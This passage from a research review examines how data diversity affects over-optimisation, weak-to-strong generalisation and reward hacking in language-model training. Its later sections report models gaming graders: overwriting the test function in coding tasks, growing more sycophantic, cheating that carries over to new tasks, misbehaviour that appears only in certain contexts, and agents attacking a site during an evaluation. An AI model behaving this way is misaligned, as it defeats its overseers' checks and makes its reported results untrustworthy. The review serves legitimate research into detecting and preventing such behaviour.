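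A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model ranked these responses for training, and a 6.9-billion-parameter one scored the trained models. No person judged the responses. One training method used the whole ranking, and the other imitated the top-ranked response. The table gives average scores over all test prompts.

| Language model and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
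|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, whole ranking | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, top response only | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, whole ranking | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, top response only | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Fewer prompts with more responses each scored higher in every row, by 1.5 to 2.4 points. With an eighth of the budget, four responses per prompt again scored higher than two, by 1.25 to 2.15 points. Adding prompts helped when the number of responses per prompt stayed the same. Doubling the prompts from 12,000 to 24,000, with two responses each, added 0.4 to 1.5 points, while doubling the responses from two to four, with 12,000 prompts, added 2.5 to 3.0. The LLaMA results come from one run each, but GPT-4's comparisons of the LLaMA models' answers supported the same conclusion.

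The advantage of extra responses may have little to do with diversity. If a model imitates only the top-ranked response to each prompt, moving from 24,000 prompts with two responses to 12,000 with four halves the number of texts it learns from, but each text is the best of four instead of the best of two. If the scores of the responses to a prompt were independent and normally distributed, the best of two would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four 1.03. Song, Yu and colleagues themselves point out that a good response is more likely to turn up in a longer list.

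When training uses the whole ranking, the number of comparisons depends on how many responses each prompt has, because two responses provide one comparison and four provide six. The fixed budget of 48,000 responses therefore yields 24,000 comparisons when it covers the most prompts, with two responses each, and 72,000 when it covers the fewest, with four each. A human annotator would also need more time to rank four responses than to choose between two, so equal numbers of responses would not mean equal annotation costs.

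In a further experiment, Song, Yu and colleagues made the prompts more varied while keeping their number fixed. They started with 6,000 prompts and added 6,000 more, choosing either at random or by how little their wording overlapped with that of existing prompts. The second method raised a diversity score based on word sequences from 18.86 to 19.75. Rewards rose in five of six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.87 points, and fell by 0.44 in the sixth. The average gain was about 0.25, which they call slight. The increase in diversity was also small, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger benefit from a larger increase.

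### Whether the distillation result conflicts

Tiapkin and colleagues found the opposite in distillation, where spreading a fixed number of responses over more prompts improved the gold metric on two of three datasets. Each team recommends the approach that worked better in its own experiments, so the two papers give developers contradictory advice. But the extra responses played different roles in the two studies. Tiapkin and colleagues' student model imitated every response, and all of them came from one teacher, so a fifth summary of an article added little to the first four. In the preference experiments, the extra responses came from other models and added better candidates to the ranking.

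The studies also measured different outcomes. Tiapkin and colleagues looked for deterioration late in training, over many epochs, whereas Song, Yu and colleagues report only the reward after training. They give no curve, so readers can't tell whether the ranking model's score kept rising while the larger model's score fell. Fewer prompts could improve the result after a short run and still make over-optimisation worse in a long one.

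The preference experiment would be more conclusive if the model imitated a response chosen at random from the four instead of the top-ranked one, because this would remove the benefit of selection and leave only the benefit of variety. Reporting both reward models' scores throughout a long run would show whether either allocation delays over-optimisation.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tracks a gold reward through training while varying only prompt diversity. The comparison of equal-sized samples by Wolf and colleagues comes closest. Other recent work with gold models changes the optimisation rather than the data, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the kind of reinforcement learning they study, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average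 scores more probable and the rest less probable. A small scoring error can lift a bad response above the average, and training then reinforces it. Their method gives less weight to any response that a slight change in the reward model's final layer would move across the average. It had the highest win rate under the gold model in most of their tests and needs no new preference data, but they did not compare it with collecting broader data.

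### Human judgement and gold reward models

A gold reward model defines the true reward in an experiment, but it is also a trained network with errors of its own. For the riddle about holes and water, best-of-n with 30,000 samples selected a definition of a pothole. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48, although most people would say "A sponge" is the better answer.

Errors like this become more serious if the gold and proxy models share them. If both overrate long answers, for example, a language model can raise both scores by writing longer ones. The measured gap between proxy and gold scores could then be smaller than the gap between the proxy and human judgement. Gao and colleagues built both models from the same family of language models, as did Tang and colleagues, and the two reward models in the prompts-against-responses study came from the same open-source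 project. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real training.

The gold model's labels are also more consistent than people's. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference, whereas people contradict one another and themselves. An experiment with one gold model therefore can't show whether recruiting a wider range of annotators, one of the main ways a developer might diversify preference data, would make a reward model more robust. It also can't reveal cases where people's choices fail to reflect what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would give that behaviour a high score.

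These weaknesses matter especially in a study of prompt diversity. The gold model's scores are most reliable on prompts like those in its own training data, and least reliable on the unusual prompts an experimenter would add to test the value of diversity. A change in the gold score on those prompts could therefore reflect either the language model's quality or the gold model's mistakes. Having human judges rate responses to a sample of the unusual prompts would help to separate the two.

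## Weak labellers and rule-based tasks with known answers

Gold reward models are least reliable on unusual prompts, so they are a poor way to measure whether such prompts help. Two other designs avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right answer to every input. In one, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels on questions that already have an answer key. In the other, the experimenter invents the task, such as a rule for rewriting strings or a game with a coin to collect. Results from both designs suggest that variety helps when it includes examples where following a shortcut gives a different result from pursuing the real goal, and the supervisor labels those examples correctly.

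### Students that learn a weak labeller's mistakes

The standard experiment comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. A copy of the larger model trained on correct labels supplied a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

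PGR = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller).

If the labeller scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 50 per cent. A student that copies its labeller perfectly has a PGR of zero.

The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language classification tasks, but students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of it on data for training ChatGPT's reward models.

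When the student was much more capable than its labeller, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked would have added about 5 points of PGR on the reward-model data and 15 on the language tasks. A developer without true labels could only stop when agreement with the weak labels peaked, and on the language tasks this was 10 points worse than stopping by the true labels. As in over-optimisation, the best score on the imperfect measure came at a different point in training from the best true performance.

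The students had seen each example at most once, so repetition can't explain the decline. In the T5 experiments, by contrast, students trained on fresh responses kept improving for 50 epochs. Burns and colleagues' students may have declined because they knew more than their labellers and lost some of that advantage as they learned to agree with them. When student and labeller were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout. Burns and colleagues also note that a student fitted to unlimited weak labels should imitate its labeller perfectly.

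Their most successful remedy on the language tasks was to add a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. This used no new data, and with the smallest labeller and the largest student it raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. In preliminary tests with artificial labelling errors, students also did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

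*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) explains early stopping mathematically. In its model, the student learns each part of the task at a different speed and picks up the labeller's random variation more slowly, so for a period it has learned the task but not that variation. But if the labeller can't represent part of the task, no stopping time yields more than a constant-factor improvement. This is close to Hara and Hino's result for a teacher with a missing factor.

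### Overlap density

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, ask which examples let a strong student model surpass the weak model that labels its training data. They distinguish easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both. The weak model labels these examples well by using the easy pattern, and the student can then learn that the hard pattern predicts the same labels.

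Suppose a weak model judges product reviews by words such as "excellent" and "awful", but can't interpret a remark like "I sent it back the next day". It correctly labels 95 per cent of the reviews that contain such words and guesses on those that don't. A student model trained on these labels learns what the harder remarks mean from how often they appear in reviews with each label.

| Reviews with only the hard clue | Reviews with both clues | Labels that agree with the hard clue |
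|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| 400 | 200 | 390 of 600 (65%) |
| 800 | 200 | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| 400 | 400 | 580 of 800 (72.5%) |

If no reviews contain both clues, the labels contain no information about the hard clue, however many reviews the developer collects. Adding 200 reviews with both clues strengthens the signal, but adding 400 of the kind that the weak model finds hardest weakens it.

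In real datasets, nobody knows which examples overlap, so Shin and colleagues had to estimate this. They classed examples on which the weak model had low confidence as hard-only, and counted the others as overlapping if their internal representations resembled those of the hard-only group. They then built training sets with overlap shares from 0 to 100 per cent. The labeller was a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 8B. Across 19 datasets, the student generally improved as the share rose, from sometimes doing worse than its labeller to approaching the ceiling.

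They also ran a synthetic test with known patterns, starting with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and adding overlapping ones five at a time. Accuracy improved most on hard-only test examples, as the theory predicts, though each step increased both the amount of data and the overlap density.

In their most practical test, an algorithm chose between two data sources with estimated overlaps of 90 and 10 per cent. It sampled both, then favoured whichever seemed to have more overlap. On some datasets, this produced better students than sampling from the sources at random. Random sampling gave a broader mix of data, so the improvement came from narrowing the data towards the source with more overlap.

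In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove a version of the idea for simple image classifiers. A picture of a dog might show its face, which is easy to recognise, its tail, which is harder, or both. The weak network performs at chance on pictures with only the hard feature, however it is trained. With abundant data, a strong network trained on the weak network's labels can reach almost zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with some of those labels. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the strong network fitted every label, its test error rose back to nearly the weak network's level. Their proof requires pictures with both features to outnumber those with only the hard one by a large factor, which fits the dilution in the table.

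The student may also learn the hard pattern from data other than the weakly labelled examples. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a model in which the student gets easy, task-specific features from the teacher and hard ones from its own earlier training on broader data. If large language models learn this way, the variety of the pre-training data may matter more than the variety of the weakly labelled examples.

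### Broader data with a biased labeller

Making the student's data more balanced can even reduce the student's advantage over the teacher that labels it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Animals in unusual surroundings form a minority group. Let p be the minority's share of the labelled data that trained the teacher, and q its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

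In their regression model, the student always surpasses the teacher when p = q and there are enough labels. When p and q differ, the student may fail to surpass the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as (q − p)² grows. If photographs with unusual surroundings make up 5 per cent of the teacher's data, raising their share of the student's data from 5 to 10 per cent gives a squared difference of 0.0025, while raising it to 50 per cent gives 0.2025. A likely reason is that a teacher trained on few such photographs labels them badly, and the student's balanced data contains many more of these bad labels. Balancing the teacher's data to the same degree would remove the mismatch.

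Liu and colleagues improved their students by retraining them on only the examples they were most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly tries to identify which weak labels to trust, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful subsets of noisily labelled biological data.

Some evidence still favours including a range of difficulties. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training only on easy or only on hard examples did not consistently generalise to the other. A student therefore needs hard examples, but a weak labeller is most likely to get those wrong. Overlapping examples are valuable because they include the hard material and still receive reliable labels. The weak-to-strong results support collecting more of these examples, but not breadth for its own sake.

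### How many tasks prevent memorisation

With invented tasks, researchers can vary the number of tasks while controlling everything else. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to solve small regression problems. Each prompt lists inputs and the outputs that a hidden rule produces from them, and the model predicts the next output. A rule is a set of eight weights, and each output is the weighted sum of the eight numbers in its input, plus noise. The training rules come from a fixed list, but the test also uses new ones.

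A simpler case with one weight shows the two strategies available to the model. Suppose the training list contains only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and a prompt gives outputs of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 for inputs of 1, 2 and 3. A model that relies on the list will choose "multiply by 3", which fits better, and predict 12 for an input of 4. A model that instead uses ridge regression, which estimates the weight from the prompt and shrinks it slightly towards zero, will get a weight of about 2.36 and predict 9.4. The correct answer, ignoring noise, is 9.6.

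Relying on the list gives the lowest possible error on the training rules, so that error is the proxy metric and error on new rules is the gold metric. In the main experiment, the model's behaviour changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Training on more prompts per rule moved the model towards the list below this threshold but towards ridge regression above it, even though relying on the list would still have given a lower training loss.

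Raventós and colleagues also followed a smaller transformer throughout training. With fewer than roughly 2,900 rules, its predictions on new problems moved towards those of ridge regression and then away from them, giving another U-shaped curve. Over most of that range, the training time before the turning point grew in proportion to the number of rules raised to the power 0.47, so doubling the number of rules delayed the turning point by about 39 per cent. Above roughly 2,900 rules, there was no turning point, even in runs four times as long.

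This is stronger evidence for diversity than the T5 test with fewer articles, where the less varied prompts were also repeated more often. Every regression prompt contained new inputs and noise, so fresh data alone did not prevent the late deterioration. Above the threshold, using each rule more often improved the results, so repeating a task isn't necessarily harmful.

The threshold depends on the setup. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Making the smaller transformer wider or deeper also raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to count tasks in ordinary language data, so their numbers are no guide to how many tasks a language model needs.

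### Rewriting strings

A task closer to following instructions shows a similar jump. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) gave a small GPT-2 model a replacement rule and a string of letters. The model had to apply the rule to the first match, so the rule "ab becomes xy" turns "cabab" into "cxyab". The training set always contained a million examples, and the test used rules the model had not seen.

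Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never succeeded on new rules, despite having thousands of examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always succeeded, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. Success on new rules rose abruptly at around 400 training rules.

Having many rules wasn't enough if they were all alike. Zhang and colleagues built three restricted families of rules, in which the strings repeated single letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated a pattern ("abcabc") or mirrored one ("abccbaabc"). Models trained on one family could apply new rules of the same kind but scored zero on less restricted rules. Mixing the first two families did not help, but mixing all three did, provided there were more than 500 rules. One possible explanation is that each family allows a shortcut. If every letter comes in a block of three, for instance, a model can find a match by checking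 one letter in each block. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not examine how the models found their matches.

Another test varied how many times the target text appeared in each training string. With 1,000 rules, models trained on a single count (1, 10, 15 or 20) scored between 28 and 71 per cent on test strings where the count ranged from 1 to 20. Models trained on a mixture of five counts scored 94 per cent. With 200 rules, even models trained on the mixture scored zero, so the models needed both enough rules and enough variety in the strings.

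A later version of the work, *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), moved to algebra and a pre-trained model, Mistral 7B. Training on more distinct algebraic rules again improved performance on unseen rules, with the total held at 50,000 examples. When the model only had to specialise in a few rules and apply them to more complicated expressions, adding some unrelated rules improved accuracy, but adding too many reduced it because they displaced examples of the rules the model needed.

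### Moving the coin

The shortcut is hard to observe directly in the regression and rewriting experiments, but much easier to see in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. When the agents could pass through the end wall, they kept moving right in all 114 trials in which they reached it.

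The training levels were already diverse, because a program generated their layouts and obstacles. This diversity trained the agents to move competently through unfamiliar levels, but not to prefer the coin to the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped more.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so a success rate alone can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 standard levels collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of randomised levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference could be due only to better avoidance of hazards.

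*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could later find coins at any position. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. A little variety may therefore not be enough if the shortcut still works most of the time.

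### When the supervisor rewards the shortcut

Suppose two agents each play 100 levels, one always going right and the other always seeking the coin. Counting their rewards shows the mechanism. In the varied set, two coins lie off the route to the right-hand wall, and collecting a coin ends the level, as in the real game.

| Training levels | Supervisor rewards | Agent that goes right | Agent that seeks the coin |
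|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the coin at the wall | Collecting the coin | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 with the coin at the wall | Collecting the coin | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 98 with the coin at the wall, 2 elsewhere | Collecting the coin | 98 | 100 |
| 98 with the coin at the wall, 2 elsewhere | Reaching the wall | 100 | 98 |

The extra 9,900 levels may contain thousands of new obstacles, but the two strategies still earn the same reward on them. Adding two levels that separate the strategies gives the coin strategy a higher total reward, provided that the supervisor rewards the coin. If it rewards the wall, the shortcut earns more on those two levels, and adding more of them widens the gap. Langosco and colleagues' agents had a correct reward throughout, as did the models in the regression and rewriting tasks, apart from random noise. Their success with varied data therefore doesn't show that variety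 can correct a faulty supervisor.

Many supervisors are right on some examples and wrong on others. If the examples that separate the true goal from the shortcut all carry equal weight, pursuing the goal scores higher than taking the shortcut only when the supervisor favours the goal on more than half of them. The weak labeller in the review example is right on exactly half of the reviews that contain only the hard clue, so adding those reviews supplied no useful signal.

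Overlapping examples place two patterns together, whereas CoinRun's agents needed them apart. The results seem to conflict because the student has to learn something different in each task. In the reviews, both clues are valid, and the student can learn the hard one from the trustworthy label that the easy one provides. In CoinRun, the coin just happened to be at the right-hand end, so the agent has to stop relying on that location.

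A model that predicts exactly what a consistent supervisor will reward always earns full marks, whatever prompts the developer adds. Burns and colleagues expect unlimited weak labels to produce this perfect imitation. More varied prompts can help only by making imitation harder to learn than the true task, and results with the confidence loss suggest that changing the objective may do this more directly. Developers could also have a more reliable supervisor label a small set of examples on which imitation and the true task give different answers. Those labels might help more than a much larger number from the original supervisor. In CoinRun, levels that separated the shortcut from the goal made a large difference even at 2 per cent of the total, but those levels always had the right reward, and the other 98 per cent never contradicted them.

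## Reinforcement learning with flawed graders and reports from developers

In real training runs, developers have to estimate quality from test questions and human judges. In the most detailed report from such a run, adding five million prompts brought no improvement, but adding a selected tenth of them did. Another developer reports that mixing several kinds of task can prevent over-optimisation, although other explanations also fit its results. Variety can also do harm when graders are flawed, because a model that learns to exploit the grading of one task may start to do the same on others.

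### Five million extra prompts

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at ByteDance to improve RLHF by using many more prompts. The team added five million prompts, mostly from open sources, to an original million on mathematics, coding, creative writing and other subjects. A model with about 25 billion parameters, trained on the enlarged set, had an average test score of 37.7, the same as a model trained on the original million. Its score peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then fell, much like the gold reward curves in the synthetic experiments.

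The training used graders of different strengths. For tasks such as coding, a program checked the answer by running it. For other reasoning tasks, a generative reward model (a language model that compares two answers) compared the answer from the model being trained with a known correct one. Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no correct answer, so the generative reward model compared the answer with one that an ordinary reward model had picked from several attempts by an earlier version of the model being trained.

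Test scores rose throughout training on the tasks with program checks. They rose until about step 2,800 on tasks with known answers, and until about step 2,100 on tasks without known answers. Shen and colleagues conclude that program checks are the hardest to exploit. But the graders covered different subjects, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

To find out why the extra prompts hadn't helped, the team looked at the rewards. A score of 0.5 meant that the grader rated the model's answer as good as the reference, and the answers to about 90 per cent of the new prompts scored higher. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The model had learned wording that raised its score without improving the answer, an example of reward hacking, which means exploiting a grader's flaws to earn reward. Hacking was more common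 and more severe at higher scores.

### Breadth or better selection

The team's remedy, Pre-PPO, selects prompts before training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It ranks the new prompts by reward within each subject, keeps the lowest-scoring tenth and adds them to the original million prompts. Some subjects score higher than others, so ranking within each subject preserves the range of subjects. The totals below assume that every run included the original prompts.

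| New prompts kept | Total prompts | Share that is new | Result for the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 0% | Levels off after about 2,000 steps |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 1.5 million | 33% | Keeps improving to 4,000 steps |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 2 million | 50% | Worse than with 10% |
| Lowest-scoring 50% | 3.5 million | 71% | Worse than with 10% |
| All | 6 million | 83% | No better than with none |

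The choice of prompts evidently mattered more than breadth. If breadth were the main cause of the improvement, the larger sets should have done at least as well as the best one. Breadth may still have helped, since the best set was broader than the original.

It is less clear what made the chosen prompts good. Shen and colleagues argue that low-scoring prompts are harder to learn from and harder to exploit, but these prompts might also be better written than the rest. As the team kept more new prompts, the original ones, some of which came from human annotators, made up a smaller part of the training data. A run with half a million new prompts chosen at random would show how much the ranking contributed, but the ablations vary only the cut-off.

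A low score can mean that the grader is hard to fool, that the task is hard, or that the model hasn't yet found a trick that works. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a 2026 benchmark of text games in which cheating is detectable, found that most of the five models tested cheated more as the games became harder. The benchmark gives models a way to cheat at every level of difficulty, whereas Pre-PPO discards prompts on which the model already scores well, including those where it scores well by cheating. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which prompts are safe, but a developer could check by having people read a sample of the answers at each score level.

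The gains were modest but fairly consistent. On the team's harder test set, Pre-PPO alone raised the average score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on code first, then adding mathematics and finally the other subjects, brought it to 35.4. Human judges scored the model trained with both methods at 67.6 and the baseline at 64.4. The test-set scores came from each run's best checkpoint within 4,000 steps, so the improvement was not due only to avoiding deterioration late in training.

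A further analysis by Shen and colleagues complicates the case for response diversity. They generated five responses to each prompt and measured how much the wording differed. Pre-PPO had tended to remove creative prompts with very different responses and mathematics prompts with nearly identical ones. Putting the mathematics prompts back helped slightly, so they attributed the harm to the creative prompts. Without a correct answer to compare against, the grader could detect large differences between responses but not small ones. Widely varied responses may therefore have given the model more chances to learn the grader's crude preferences.

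### Mixing subjects and graders

The Allen Institute for AI trained its open Olmo 3 reasoning models with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts: some 30,000 each for mathematics and for following precise instructions, 23,000 for code and 21,000 for general chat (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Programs graded the mathematics, instruction-following and code responses, and a language model judged the chat responses.

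When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to follow precise instructions, its score on IFEval, a test of that skill, rose while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell. Training on the full mixture gave a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. They conclude that mixing data from varied domains "can prevent over-optimization".

The narrow run fits the pattern of over-optimisation if the developer wants responses that are well written as well as compliant with instructions, because the programs checked only compliance. But adding chat prompts also added a second grader, which rewarded chat quality directly. The team credits this grader with keeping the responses well formed. To isolate the effect of broader prompts, an experimenter could add the same chat prompts, attach formatting instructions to them, and reward the model only for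 following those instructions.

In each subject the team plotted, the mixed run earned less training reward than a run on that subject alone, although its test scores were similar or better. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing may have prevented some reward hacking. However, the mixed run also had less training in each subject. If every training batch is the same size and divides equally among four subjects, a mixed run has trained on only as many mathematics problems after 1,000 steps as a mathematics-only run has after 250.

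Memorisation could also raise training reward without improving test scores. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on a fixed set of mathematics problems, with eight new attempts at each problem per epoch. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72 per cent. The model seems to have become more reliable on familiar problems, with no sign that it was fooling the answer checker. The Olmo team's single-subject runs may have gained some of their extra reward in the same way.

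The later epochs also made the model's attempts less varied. Between epochs 5 and 20, its single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks barely changed (37.3 to 37.7 per cent), but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent, despite the use of fresh responses. On difficult benchmarks, training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its 256-attempt score above that of the untrained model. As with Pre-PPO, choosing problems carefully helped, though here the grader was probably sound and the benefit came from focusing training on what the model couldn't yet do.

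The Olmo experiments are useful evidence that a developer can train on several subjects at once without giving up performance in any of them. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the team did not count how often each model exploited its graders.

### Exploits that carry over to other tasks

If many graders have flaws, training on more tasks exposes the model to more flaws. The model may learn only a separate trick for each grader, or it may learn a general habit of working out what a grader checks and aiming for that.

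An early experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo found some evidence of such a habit. Researchers trained the model on four sets of multiple-choice questions that rewarded undesirable answers, such as agreeing with the user's opinion. In each of 15 rounds, it learned from the best-scoring of its five attempts at each question. On four new datasets that allowed other kinds of reward hacking, the trained model hacked 2.6 times as often on average, with increases of 1 to 19 percentage points. It also reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated. This result is mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is now several generations old and the exploits were simple enough for it to understand.

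More recent models show the effect too. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find exploits in a reward model. When they trained it only to cheat on coding tests, it also became more sycophantic, and the rate at which it gave up correct answers after a user disagreed rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent.

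Training on sycophancy, excessive length and code together led to more exploitation than training on any one of them, with sycophancy reaching 68.9 per cent and cheating on code 59.7 per cent. This comparison overstates the danger of variety, though, because the model trained on all three tasks was directly rewarded for every kind of exploit the researchers measured. Testing each model on a fourth, unfamiliar exploit would be more informative.

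Carry-over isn't always so strong. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it on School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset of text tasks in which the model is told about an exploitable grading method. In one task, the model has to write a thank-you note and is told that its score depends on the number of phrases such as "grateful". After training, the model cheated only slightly more often on these tasks, although its rate of cheating on one set of unfamiliar coding tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. It already cheated often on School of Reward Hacks before training, which left less room for an increase.

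In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. However, this is a case report with no comparison group.

### Harm outside the exploited task

Broader data might reduce how often a model exploits its grader, or it might leave the exploitation unchanged but stop it from affecting the model's behaviour elsewhere. A developer who tests only how the model behaves in chat could wrongly conclude that it no longer cheats on code.

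Before the coding training, Khursheed and colleagues taught some copies of gpt-oss-20b a set of written rules, one of which forbade gaming an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks. In another version, about a quarter of each training step went to questions about the rules, including some about not gaming a metric, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. The model therefore received correct supervision on a relevant principle alongside the flawed coding reward, but it cheated no less on code.

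On School of Reward Hacks, however, the copies that had learned the rules cheated about half as often as the original model after the same coding training. They had also cheated less on these tasks before that training, so most of the difference probably came from the earlier lessons rather than the questions mixed in later. Khursheed and colleagues note that they mixed in single questions and answers, whereas the coding tasks took many steps, and that multi-step examples of honest work might do better. Such examples would separate cheating from honest work, as moving the coin separated the two goals in CoinRun.

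Mixing in good examples can hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, mixed in different proportions with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time.

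A simpler dataset of recipes shows what the models may have learned. Recipes with fish always included a poisonous ingredient, while the others were safe. When poisonous recipes made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. None of the safe recipes contained fish, so they taught the model to behave well only when fish were absent.

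Good examples added afterwards had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the code data. They report a similar result from Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, where misbehaviour in some contexts survived later training from human feedback. These findings suggest that safety data needs to cover the situations in which the model learned to misbehave, and that a large number of pleasant conversations is a poor substitute. The experiments with code and recipes trained models to imitate fixed examples, so the effects of reinforcement learning might differ in size.

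Another method, inoculation prompting, changes how the model interprets the bad behaviour. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the exploit, then remove it before use. In one test in *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models still exploited a loophole nearly every time with such an instruction, but almost never without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction, or a harmless one with similar wording, can later trigger wider misbehaviour, although training on the model's own responses reduced this effect.

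### Defences aimed directly at exploits

Broadening the grader's training data is a more direct defence, provided the new data includes the responses it overrates. Beigi and colleagues used the exploit-seeking model described above to produce such responses, retrained the reward model on them, and compared this with other defences. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model classified code solutions as cheating or not, and separate tests measured how many solutions were correct.

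| Defence | Sycophancy (%) | Cheating on code (%) | Correct code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining on exploits reduced both kinds of reward hacking more than a KL penalty or averaging several reward models did. This agrees with the earlier finding that comparisons from later rounds of RLHF make a reward model harder to over-optimise. The experiment doesn't include a reward model retrained on an equal number of ordinary comparisons, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from targeting the exploits.

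The auditor did better still. It is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. During training, the language model's reward shrinks when that probability is low. This helped because genuine and exploitative answers could receive almost identical scores while producing different activity inside the reward model. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, and the paper acknowledges that it may miss failures that come from the preference data.

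Experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, show that varied problems help little when they all share a loophole. The model trained on programming problems, and in every one it could replace the function that tested its answer. It learned to do so within about 100 steps in every run, and afterwards cheated on 79 per cent of test problems that had the loophole. Penalising every instance of cheating cut the rate to about zero without harming the model's programming. Discarding those instances from training instead left a rate of 0.9 per cent.

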